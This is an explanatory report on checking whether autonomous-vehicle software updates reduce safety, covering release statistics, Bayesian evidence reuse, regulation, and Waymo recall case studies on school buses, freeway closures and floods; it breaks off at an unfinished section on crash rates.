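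Retiring a rule is the most dangerous change, because a rule that has never blocked anything may still be needed. If a hazard turns up on average once per 10 million miles, there is a 37% chance that the fleet drives 10 million miles without meeting it. A few hundred rules take up almost no memory, so saving memory doesn't justify the risk. Better reasons to retire a rule are that another rule covers the same actions, or that the cause of the hazard is gone, for example because the company has replaced a faulty sensor in every car.

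A better policy can also make a rule unnecessary, but engineers have to check that the policy avoids the mistake without the rule's help. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, mastering the game didn't reliably stop the program from trying blocked moves. Engineers can replay the old crash in a simulator with the rule switched off to see whether the policy repeats the mistake. On the road, they can leave the rule on and count how often it blocks the policy. Any blocks show that the policy hasn't learned to avoid the mistake. An absence of blocks may only mean that the hazard didn't arise, so the operator also needs to count how often the cars met the situation the rule describes.

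## Checking that an update has not reduced safety

When engineers change a rule, retrain the policy or replace a perception network, they produce a candidate for the next release. The candidate may fix the mistake behind the last crash but drive worse in other situations. Before installing it in every car, an operator can check it against the rule database, replay old crashes, search a simulator for new failures and try it on a few cars while keeping the old release ready to restore. These steps catch different kinds of safety regression, but none of them can detect a small rise in the rate of rare crashes.

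### Checking the rules and replaying the crashes

The quickest check runs the candidate policy on recorded driving and counts how often it tries to break a rule. For each recorded state s, the software adds up the probability that the policy gives to forbidden actions, then averages over all N states:

V = (1/N) Σ π(a | s) · (1 − S(s, a))

If V rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the new policy attempts forbidden actions three times as often and relies more on the shield. Engineers can also count the states where the shield blocks every action.

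A low V shows only that the candidate avoids mistakes that existing rules cover. It wouldn't reveal the extra lane changes in the earlier example, which no rule covered. The check can also fail if the update changes the measurements the rules use. Suppose the old perception software reports the gap between bumpers and the new software reports the distance between the vehicles' centres. For two vehicles 6 metres long, a 15-metre gap now appears as 21 metres, so a rule that requires 20 metres lets the car hold its speed. Engineers can find this error by running both releases on the same raw sensor recordings and comparing when each rule blocks an action.

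The next step is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether the change broke anything. A fleet's tests are the recorded crashes and variations it already keeps for checking rule changes, plus its near misses. Some of these recordings have to stay out of the training data, because a network can learn the right response to a particular recording without learning the general lesson. Also, as described earlier, the road users in a replay don't react to what the candidate does.

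Engineers need to compare the old and new releases scenario by scenario, because totals can hide a regression. If both releases fail 50 of 10,000 scenarios, the new one may still have fixed 20 old failures and introduced 20 new ones. Engineers need to explain each new failure.

The tests should cover the policy and the shield together. Suppose the old policy makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the shield stops 99 of them. The new policy makes only 50, but they are less familiar and the shield stops 47. The policy has become safer, yet the car now crashes three times per million miles instead of once. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that changing the learned part of a vehicle also changes the set of failures that its safety system has to handle.

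### Searching for failures that no car has met

Replays can't test for failures that have never happened. A search algorithm can look for them by running a simulator many times and focusing increasingly on scenarios where the candidate comes close to crashing.

In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) used such searches to retrain a simulated car that had to follow another vehicle on a straight highway. Four numbers defined each scenario: the two starting speeds, the gap between the vehicles, and the front vehicle's target speed. After 300,000 steps of training, a search algorithm tried 8,192 scenarios, looking for the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing). The researchers added these scenarios to a library and continued training the same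 network. Half of the new training episodes were random, and half came from the library, with the most weight on scenarios from the latest searches.

The researchers repeated this for three generations, with a separate agent for each search method. The agents collided less often in randomly chosen scenarios after each generation. The researchers then tested the final agents on 1,000 risky scenarios the agents had not seen, all with a time to collision below five seconds.

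| Search method used in training | How it chooses scenarios | Collisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | At regular intervals | 328 |
| Monte Carlo | At random | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Where a statistical model predicts a close call | 137 |
| Cross-entropy | Closer and closer to the dangerous cases already found | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | By repeatedly varying the most dangerous cases | 27 |

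These are averages over five runs, and most of the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. However, the researchers used the last three methods to find the test scenarios, so the test resembled those three agents' training more than the other two's. They also tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following another vehicle. It had no collisions, though it came closer to the vehicle in front on average, while the best agent still crashed in 2.7% of cases after three rounds of retraining.

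Dagdanov and colleagues report total collisions, which can drop even if an updated agent fails scenarios that its predecessor passed. Anyone using this method to approve releases would also need to know how many such scenarios there are.

A search covers only the quantities engineers let it vary, which in this study left out steering, other traffic and perception errors. The number of failures it finds doesn't measure the crash rate, because the search deliberately looks for dangerous scenarios. If it finds fewer failures in a new release, the release may be safer, or its weak spots may lie elsewhere. Engineers should therefore run a new search on every candidate as well as replay the failures found in the last one.

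### How many miles a comparison needs

Suppose a release drives m miles without a single event of some kind, such as an injury crash. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r = 3/m

A release that has driven 10 million miles without an injury crash could therefore still have a true rate of one per 3.3 million miles. The same formula applies to replays. A candidate that passes 300 random variations of a crash could still fail 1% of all such variations.

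The numbers are much larger for deaths. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. It adds that any change to the code invalidates this evidence.

Comparing two releases takes even more driving, because chance affects both counts. Let λ be the number of events expected under the old release and d the proportional rise under the new one, so d is 0.2 for a rise of 20%. If both releases drive the same distance, the expected difference is λd, and its standard deviation is √(λ(2 + d)). Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an equally safe release and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The expected difference then has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations, which gives

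λ = 6.18 × (2 + d) / d²

| Rise to detect | Expected events under the old release | Miles per release at one event per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 19 million |
| 50% | 62 | 62 million |
| 20% | 340 | 340 million |
| 10% | 1,300 | 1.3 billion |

To detect a 20% rise, each release would have to drive further than Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by August 2026. The earlier example fleet of a thousand cars would need more than nine years per release. The new release needs only about half the distance if the old one has already driven much further and the two drive in similar conditions.

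A short trial that finds no significant rise in the event rate is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not risen. With 10 million miles per release and one event per million miles, a 20% rise would go undetected almost nine times out of ten.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If that thousand-car fleet gets a new release every month, it drives only about 3 million miles on each one. A month with no events puts the upper bound on the event rate at one per million miles. Twenty such months total 60 million miles and lower the bound to one per 20 million, but that bound applies to the average of the twenty releases, and the latest could be far worse.

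A long record might still be evidence of how well the company manages change. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast interview *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman suggests that if a fleet has had dozens of mishaps over about a billion miles while its software kept changing, the mishap rate reflects the company's process for making changes as well as its software. He thinks this might be a credible argument, though no company was close to that distance. The argument also assumes that the company will be as careful with the next update as with earlier ones.

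### Releasing in stages and rolling back

An operator can limit the harm from a bad release by installing it on a few cars first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding the use of a new system as evidence of safe driving builds up, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage.

The early evidence is weak on its own. If every possible event rate seemed equally likely at the start, after m clean miles the chance that the next m miles are also clean is only about one half. An operator that doubles the size of the trial after each clean stage therefore relies mainly on confidence from design, testing and simulation.

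A trial with 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day for two weeks, covers 70,000 miles. If the new release has ten injury crashes per million miles instead of one, there is still a 50% chance that none will occur during the trial. The trial can reveal frequent problems, such as cars that stop at junctions for no reason or misread a common sign. A trial in June can't show how the release drives in snow. Fifty cars may also be too few to reveal a problem that depends on the number of cars, such as a whole fleet requesting remote assistance during a power cut.

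The old and new releases also have to be compared under similar driving conditions. Suppose the old release has one event per million miles in dry weather and four in rain, and the new release has 20% more in both. If the old cars drive 25% of their miles in rain and the trial cars only 10%, the old release averages 1.75 events per million miles and the new one 1.56, so the new release looks safer even though it is worse in both kinds of weather. Assigning the two releases at random to cars that work in the same city during the same weeks avoids most of this bias.

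Operators will probably watch many measures during the trial. If they track 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% significance level, a release as safe as the current one has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Retesting the same measure every day adds false alarms. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems. It helps to decide before the trial which results will stop it, because a team that wants to ship a release can explain away almost any single alarm.

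Rolling back means reinstalling the previous release. This is quick if every car keeps a working copy, but it also brings back the mistakes that the new release fixed. If the company stores its safety rules separately from the policy, it can keep the new rules while restoring the old policy, though it has to test that combination too. If both releases have a serious hazard, rolling back doesn't help, and the operator has to keep the cars away from situations where the hazard arises or take them off the road.

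### Reusing evidence from earlier versions

Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the mileage data from earlier versions seems wasteful. Bayesian methods can reuse that data, but they require assumptions about how the versions are related.

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate, but engineers can rarely justify that much detail. The conservative method needs only a few statements they can defend. Of the priors that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

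In their example, the company is 90% confident before road testing that its cars meet an engineering target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. It wants to be 95% confident of a much weaker claim, that the rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability sits right at the edge of the claim. After m miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

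C = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−(p − ε)m))

where θ is the initial confidence, ε the target rate and p the rate in the claim. Here C reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million without the initial confidence.

The company then replaces version A with version B. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles B has to drive without a death to support the same claim, depending on how sure the company is that B is no worse than A:

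| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles needed after A's 69 million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that version A needed from scratch because the calculation for version B starts from a weaker assumption. It assumes only that B is probably no worse than A, whereas the calculation for A started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering target.

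More clean miles on version A help at first but eventually make the result for B worse. The 20% doubt includes the possibility that A was almost perfect and B isn't, and a flawless record for A fits that possibility very well. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case.

Everything therefore depends on the confidence that the update did no harm, and that number is hard to justify. By the 3/m formula, a company would need about 300 earlier updates, all known to be harmless, to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of its updates make driving less safe. For rare crashes, the sample sizes above make it practically impossible to know that all 300 were harmless.

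Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the new situation its own initial confidence as well. Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most one per 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence that the summer rate is below one per 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little.

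The 90% figure is based partly on weather and traffic data, in which adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. There is no comparable statistic for an update to a neural network, and the researchers leave software changes to future work.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, pools evidence between cars. The method divides driving into conditions, such as motorways in rain, and estimates a separate accident rate for each. The initial belief about a rate takes the form of two numbers, α and β. After r accidents in N miles, the expected rate per mile is

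(α + r) / (α + β + N)

Popov illustrates this with invented and deliberately high rates. In the most dangerous condition, α is 2 and β is 299, so the expected rate starts at 2/301, or 0.66%. Five cars then drive a combined 127 miles in that condition without an accident, which lowers the estimate to 2/428, or 0.47%. A car that had driven 7 of those miles and ignored the others' data would still estimate 0.65%.

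Each car then combines the fleet's estimates with its own mix of conditions. One car in the example spends 45 of its 100 new miles in the most dangerous condition, and another spends only 7. Neither car has had an accident, but their expected overall accident rates are about 0.26% and 0.19%, a difference that a fleet-wide average would hide.

DyAVSA assumes that the accident rate in each condition stays constant, that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others, and that cars record miles, accidents and conditions correctly. An update can break the first assumption, and the method has no term for software versions. After an update, the operator can either keep the old counts, which assumes that the update made no difference, or reset them and lose the benefit of pooling. The second assumption is also doubtful, since one fault may cause accidents both in rain and in the dark.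 Popov tested DyAVSA only on invented data because none of the crash databases he examined had enough detail.

### Accepting a new policy only if it is no worse

Some reinforcement learning methods require evidence that a new policy performs well enough before accepting it. One is high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2015. It uses one part of the recorded data to find a promising new policy and the other part to calculate a bound on that policy's performance. It accepts the policy only if the bound is good enough. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution and keeps the old policy. The method splits the data because a policy that looks best on one set of data may have done well there by chance.

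The program uses importance sampling, described earlier, to estimate the new policy's performance before that policy has driven. Suppose the old policy slows down early behind a van 20% of the time, and the new one would do so 40% of the time. Each recording in which the car slowed early then has a weight of 2 (0.4/0.2), and each of the others has a weight of 0.75 (0.6/0.8). The weighted share of recordings that end in a crash is an estimate of the new policy's crash rate. For a trip with many decisions, the program multiplies the decisions' weights together.

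This multiplication is the method's main weakness. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.25 for one decision but about 650,000 after 60 such decisions, which is one minute of driving at one decision per second. A handful of recordings then dominate the estimate, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The method also can't assess an action that the old policy never took. Many driving systems always choose the same action in the same situation, so a retrained system may do things for which the logs contain no evidence. A shield causes the same problem by keeping forbidden actions out of the data.

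An operator can apply the same principle to a road trial by requiring evidence that the new release's event rate is at most, say, 20% higher than the old one's. If the two releases are equally safe, the trial needs about 380 expected events per release to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. If the trial counts only crashes, nearly every candidate release would fail for lack of data.

A fleet that stays on the old release keeps making the mistake that the new one was meant to fix. A strict standard of proof therefore makes more sense for an update that improves comfort than for one that removes a common hazard.

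### Hard braking and other leading indicators

Because crashes are rare, operators also watch *leading indicators*, which are more frequent events that may give early warning of crashes. Hard braking is the usual example. If it happens once per 10,000 miles, a fleet must drive 3.4 million miles to collect the 340 events needed to detect a 20% rise. The thousand-car fleet drives that far in 34 days.

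Other indicators measure how close two vehicles come to a collision. If a car is 30 metres behind a van and gaining on it at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. The braking needed to avoid a crash is 10²/(2 × 30), or about 1.7 metres per second squared. Popov also describes safety performance indicators, which can track faults inside the software, such as failures to detect a pedestrian.

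There is some evidence that near misses predict crashes for human drivers. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed recordings made in about 100 cars over roughly a year. They found that the numbers of near-crashes and crashes were strongly related, although estimates based on near-crashes were biased. Popov cites later research in which a model that combined several measures, including time to collision and the braking needed, predicted crashes better than models that used only one or two.

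These findings may not hold after a software update, because the relationship between braking and crashes depends on how the driver behaves, and the update changes that behavior. A release that brakes hard at every unclear shadow will score badly on hard braking and may cause more rear-end collisions, but it could also hit fewer pedestrians. A release that fails to detect pedestrians won't brake for them, so its score may improve. To rely on an indicator, a company would have to show that the indicator rose and fell with crashes across its own earlier releases, and few companies have had enough crashes to do that.

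A disengagement occurs when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Many disengagements are near misses and worth studying, but Zhao and colleagues argue that their rate doesn't measure safety, because drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger that, by luck, doesn't cause a crash. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate can fall partly because they notice fewer of its errors. A company that reports the rate publicly has a reason to reduce it whether or not the cars become safer.

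Leading indicators are therefore better for stopping a release than for approving one. A sudden rise in hard braking is a good reason to pause a trial and look at the recordings, but a steady rate doesn't rule out a new kind of crash.

### What standards and law require

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The manufacturer has to update the argument as the product changes and use performance indicators to check the argument's assumptions in service. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so a company can follow it without showing statistically that each release is no less safe than the last.

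UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply, covers vehicle software updates in general. Manufacturers must have an audited process for managing updates and must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This last requirement doesn't cover updates that install correctly but make the vehicle drive worse.

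In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to maintain an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, adds that manufacturers must document a safety case and validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

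The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada aren't party to it and voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official quoted in the article expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, whereas WAM reported that they would do so in about a month. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, under which governments have six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, the UN regulation was not yet in force in October 2026.

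The rules leave much about updates undecided. A May 2026 list of unfinished work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes system updates and thresholds, and how in-service monitoring should work in practice. In October the European Commission proposed amendments for the next phase, which according to GlobalAutoRegs include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driving software release before it reaches the cars. NHTSA relies instead on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory national standards based on the UN rules, with more detailed technical requirements for highly automated vehicles.

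## What robotaxi recalls show about repeated mistakes

A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and recall them. The notice describes the defect, how the company learned of it and what it is doing about it. Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, so no customer has to bring a car in for repair. The remedy is usually a new software release, and Waymo has sometimes installed it on the whole fleet before filing the notice. These notices are the closest thing to a public log of how a company responds to mistakes made by a real fleet.

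### The update that made cars drive past school buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Waymo's cars are meant to do the same. They also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how that feature led to illegal passes. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo installed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

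The feature had been in the cars before August without causing this. The new predictions changed its input, so it activated in a situation where the car should have stayed still. An engineer who tested the new predictions and the old feature separately might have approved both.

In rulebook terms, the software had two goals in the wrong order of priority. Getting out of the way could override waiting for the bus, but this didn't matter while the old predictions kept them from conflicting. The fix reversed the order, so it should still work after later changes to the predictions, as long as the car recognises the bus's signals.

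Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called one of these incidents an "edge case" for a robotaxi. But school buses stop for children every school day. The rare part was the software's error, which the August release had introduced. The residual-rate calculations assume a fixed list of hazards that the fleet gradually works through, but this release added a new one.

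### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

The first event that Waymo traced to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

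Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The last cars got the fix eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, but some cars got the hotfix earlier, so not all of those miles were driven with the defect. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions linked to the defect, but knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. All 12 came after the first known event, so a fleet that never repeated a mistake would have avoided them.

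A short trial on a few cars would probably have missed the problem. The robotaxis received twelve citations in about 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. The 50-car trial described earlier covers 70,000 miles, so it would have had a 6% chance of producing a citation. The cars must have illegally passed more school buses than the police noticed, but even if they did so five times as often as they were cited, the trial would have had only a 25% chance of including such a violation. During the summer holidays, the trial cars would have met hardly any school buses.

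Replaying recordings of stopped school buses would have been a better test, because engineers could have looked for scenes where the old release waited and the new one drove on. Waymo doesn't explain in its notice what tests the August release had passed.

### The same outcome from another cause

The hotfix did not end the illegal passes. Austin's school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, at least five of them happened after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

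Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, already discussed the district's letter on 24 November, a week after the rollout ended. Some of the five may therefore have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

An incident on 12 January 2026 is more informative because every car had the hotfix by then. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was travelling along a four-lane street in Austin when it came to a school bus facing the other way, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

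The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the car stopped, as the hotfix intended, and asked a person whether the school bus's signals were active. It waited until the person wrongly answered no. A rule against moving while the signals are active wouldn't have helped, because the car was relying on that answer. It would be better for the car to recognise the signals more reliably, or for Waymo to require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. It was also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs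 route.

Some passes in Atlanta may have had another cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases between May and 11 November 2025. Any before the August release can't have resulted from a defect that the release introduced.

Whether the fleet repeated a mistake therefore depends on what counts as the same mistake. Every illegal pass is equally dangerous to a child crossing the road, whether it results from a prediction, a remote assistant or a camera that missed the stop arm. But engineers have to separate the causes because each needs its own fix. One fix can work perfectly while the total number of passes barely changes. To judge the hotfix, NHTSA needs to know how many of the later passes began with a car trying to get out of the way.

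The cause matters just as much when incidents only look related. Press reports often mention the school bus incidents together with a collision on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA does not mention a school bus, and the hotfix would have made no difference.

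### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026) to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA was still investigating on 20 November.

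NHTSA noted that most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that cars kept passing school buses and the recall had not solved the wider problem. But this doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The defect was widespread for about nine weeks, while the next 50 weeks included perhaps 38 weeks of school. If there had been 100 incidents, 40 before the fix was complete and 60 after, the number per school week would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.6. That rate would have risen only if more than about 80% of the incidents came after the fix. A growing fleet and closer attention from school districts would also have increased the later count.

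Waymo's reply has weaknesses too. Its wording suggests that the company was still receiving citations around March, four months after the fix. A citation also depends on someone recording the pass and reporting it, and the first event that Waymo traced to the defect didn't lead to a citation.

Still, the absence of citations is probably not due to chance. March to early November includes about five months of school, during which Waymo would have received about 36 citations at its autumn 2025 rate. Unless enforcement almost stopped, the cars must have become much less likely to pass a stopped school bus illegally. NHTSA could settle the question by counting how many stopped buses the cars met each month and how many they passed.

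Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also defended the fix, telling KSAT in December 2025 that it had made the company's cars better than human drivers at responding to school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin, which suggests that this isn't a very demanding standard. It also differs from the aim in the 2022 papers, which allow each mistake only once, however often people make it.

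### Freeway closures

The school-bus defect came from a software change, whereas Waymo's trouble on freeways followed its expansion onto them. The company began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron reports from a press event before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so the company had thought of this hazard, at least in general terms.

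In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says that in these seven cases the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard.

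In both the second cause and the school-bus defect, a sensible precaution overrode a more important one. A closed freeway, like the power outage described earlier, affects many cars at once, and 12 of these 13 cases happened on two days.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The update improved how cars recognise construction zones, ranked those zones higher among freeway hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

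The incidents continued in the autumn. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo disclosed eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

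On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department complained that the November incidents happened after an earlier restriction and corrective action.

It is unclear whether this was the same mistake. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's explanation that cars may enter and continue along a closed lane in unusual circumstances. The June software may have failed in the situations it was meant for, or the cars may have encountered kinds of closure that it didn't cover. It is also unclear whether the rate fell between the 13 cases in the spring and the 11 in the autumn, because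 calculating it requires the number of freeway miles driven or, preferably, the number of closures the cars encountered.

### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo acted fastest after an unoccupied car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, but the car only slowed down. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep the fleet away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

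A single mistake changed the behaviour of every car before the day was over, which is close to what Shperberg and colleagues wanted. But a restriction is much less precise than a safety rule. It forbids whole roads instead of single actions, so nearly everything it blocks would have been safe. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't have to know exactly why the car made the mistake. A precise rule would probably require the car to stop for deep water. The software would then have to tell a flood from a harmless puddle, because stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous.

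The restriction also worked only as well as Waymo could predict floods. CBS News reports that the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. A restriction doesn't correct the mistake, so the hazard returns when the operator lifts the restriction. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May.

For another recall in November, Waymo went straight to a software fix. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

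At that moment the car's sensors showed an ordinary clear junction. A shield that checks only the latest observation would have allowed the car to go, because the danger lay in an instruction given a few seconds earlier. The shield's observation therefore has to include the instruction for as long as it applies.

The time from the first event to a change in every car varied widely:

| Recall | First event given | Restriction | Software fix in every car |
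|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the notice | 17 November 2025, after 56 days |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | From about 20 April, again from 19 May | 29 June 2026, after 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Not ready in May 2026 |
| Officers directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026, after 182 days |
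| Closed freeway lanes | October or early November 2026 | 11 November | Not ready in November 2026 |

A restriction helps only if the operator imposes it soon enough. Five of the six Phoenix cases happened eight days after the first. On November 9, three cars entered closed lanes, four days after the incident near Burlingame and two days before the freeway rides stopped. A temporary ban after the first case in each group would have prevented the later ones, but it would also have cancelled many safe trips.

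### Earlier recalls and another operator

By the end of November 2026, Waymo had filed eight recalls under separate NHTSA numbers, two in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026. Press counts often differ because they cover different periods. Amendments can also cause confusion, since NHTSA published two versions of the construction-zone notice under one number. Vehicle counts are also a poor measure of the problem, because many of the 3,791 vehicles Waymo recalled over flooding were among the 3,871 it recalled over construction zones.

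Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists towed vehicles and poles as the subjects of the two 2024 recalls. The towed-vehicle recall is the clearest example of a repeated mistake. Waymo said at the time that one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle because the software had misjudged how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. An analyst could hardly have watched the video and written a rule in that time, but a simple automatic warning to other cars about the location of the first collision might have prevented the second.

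The other 2025 recall followed minor crashes with obstacles in the road. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) with NHTSA in May 2025, but it covers only software older than the release of 7 November 2024. A recall can therefore come six months after the release that ended the problem. Four recalls in 2026 don't prove that the cars had become worse, because the fleet had grown and moved onto freeways, and the company also decides when a problem deserves a recall.

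Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed a similarly clear notice in November 2023. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, which is a sensible default after many minor collisions but here dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA that without new software a similar crash might happen once per 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 cars but never resumed driverless passenger service, so we can't tell from its record whether the fix would have worked.

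### What the crash rates show

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The company's figures, as the press reported them about a year apart, are:

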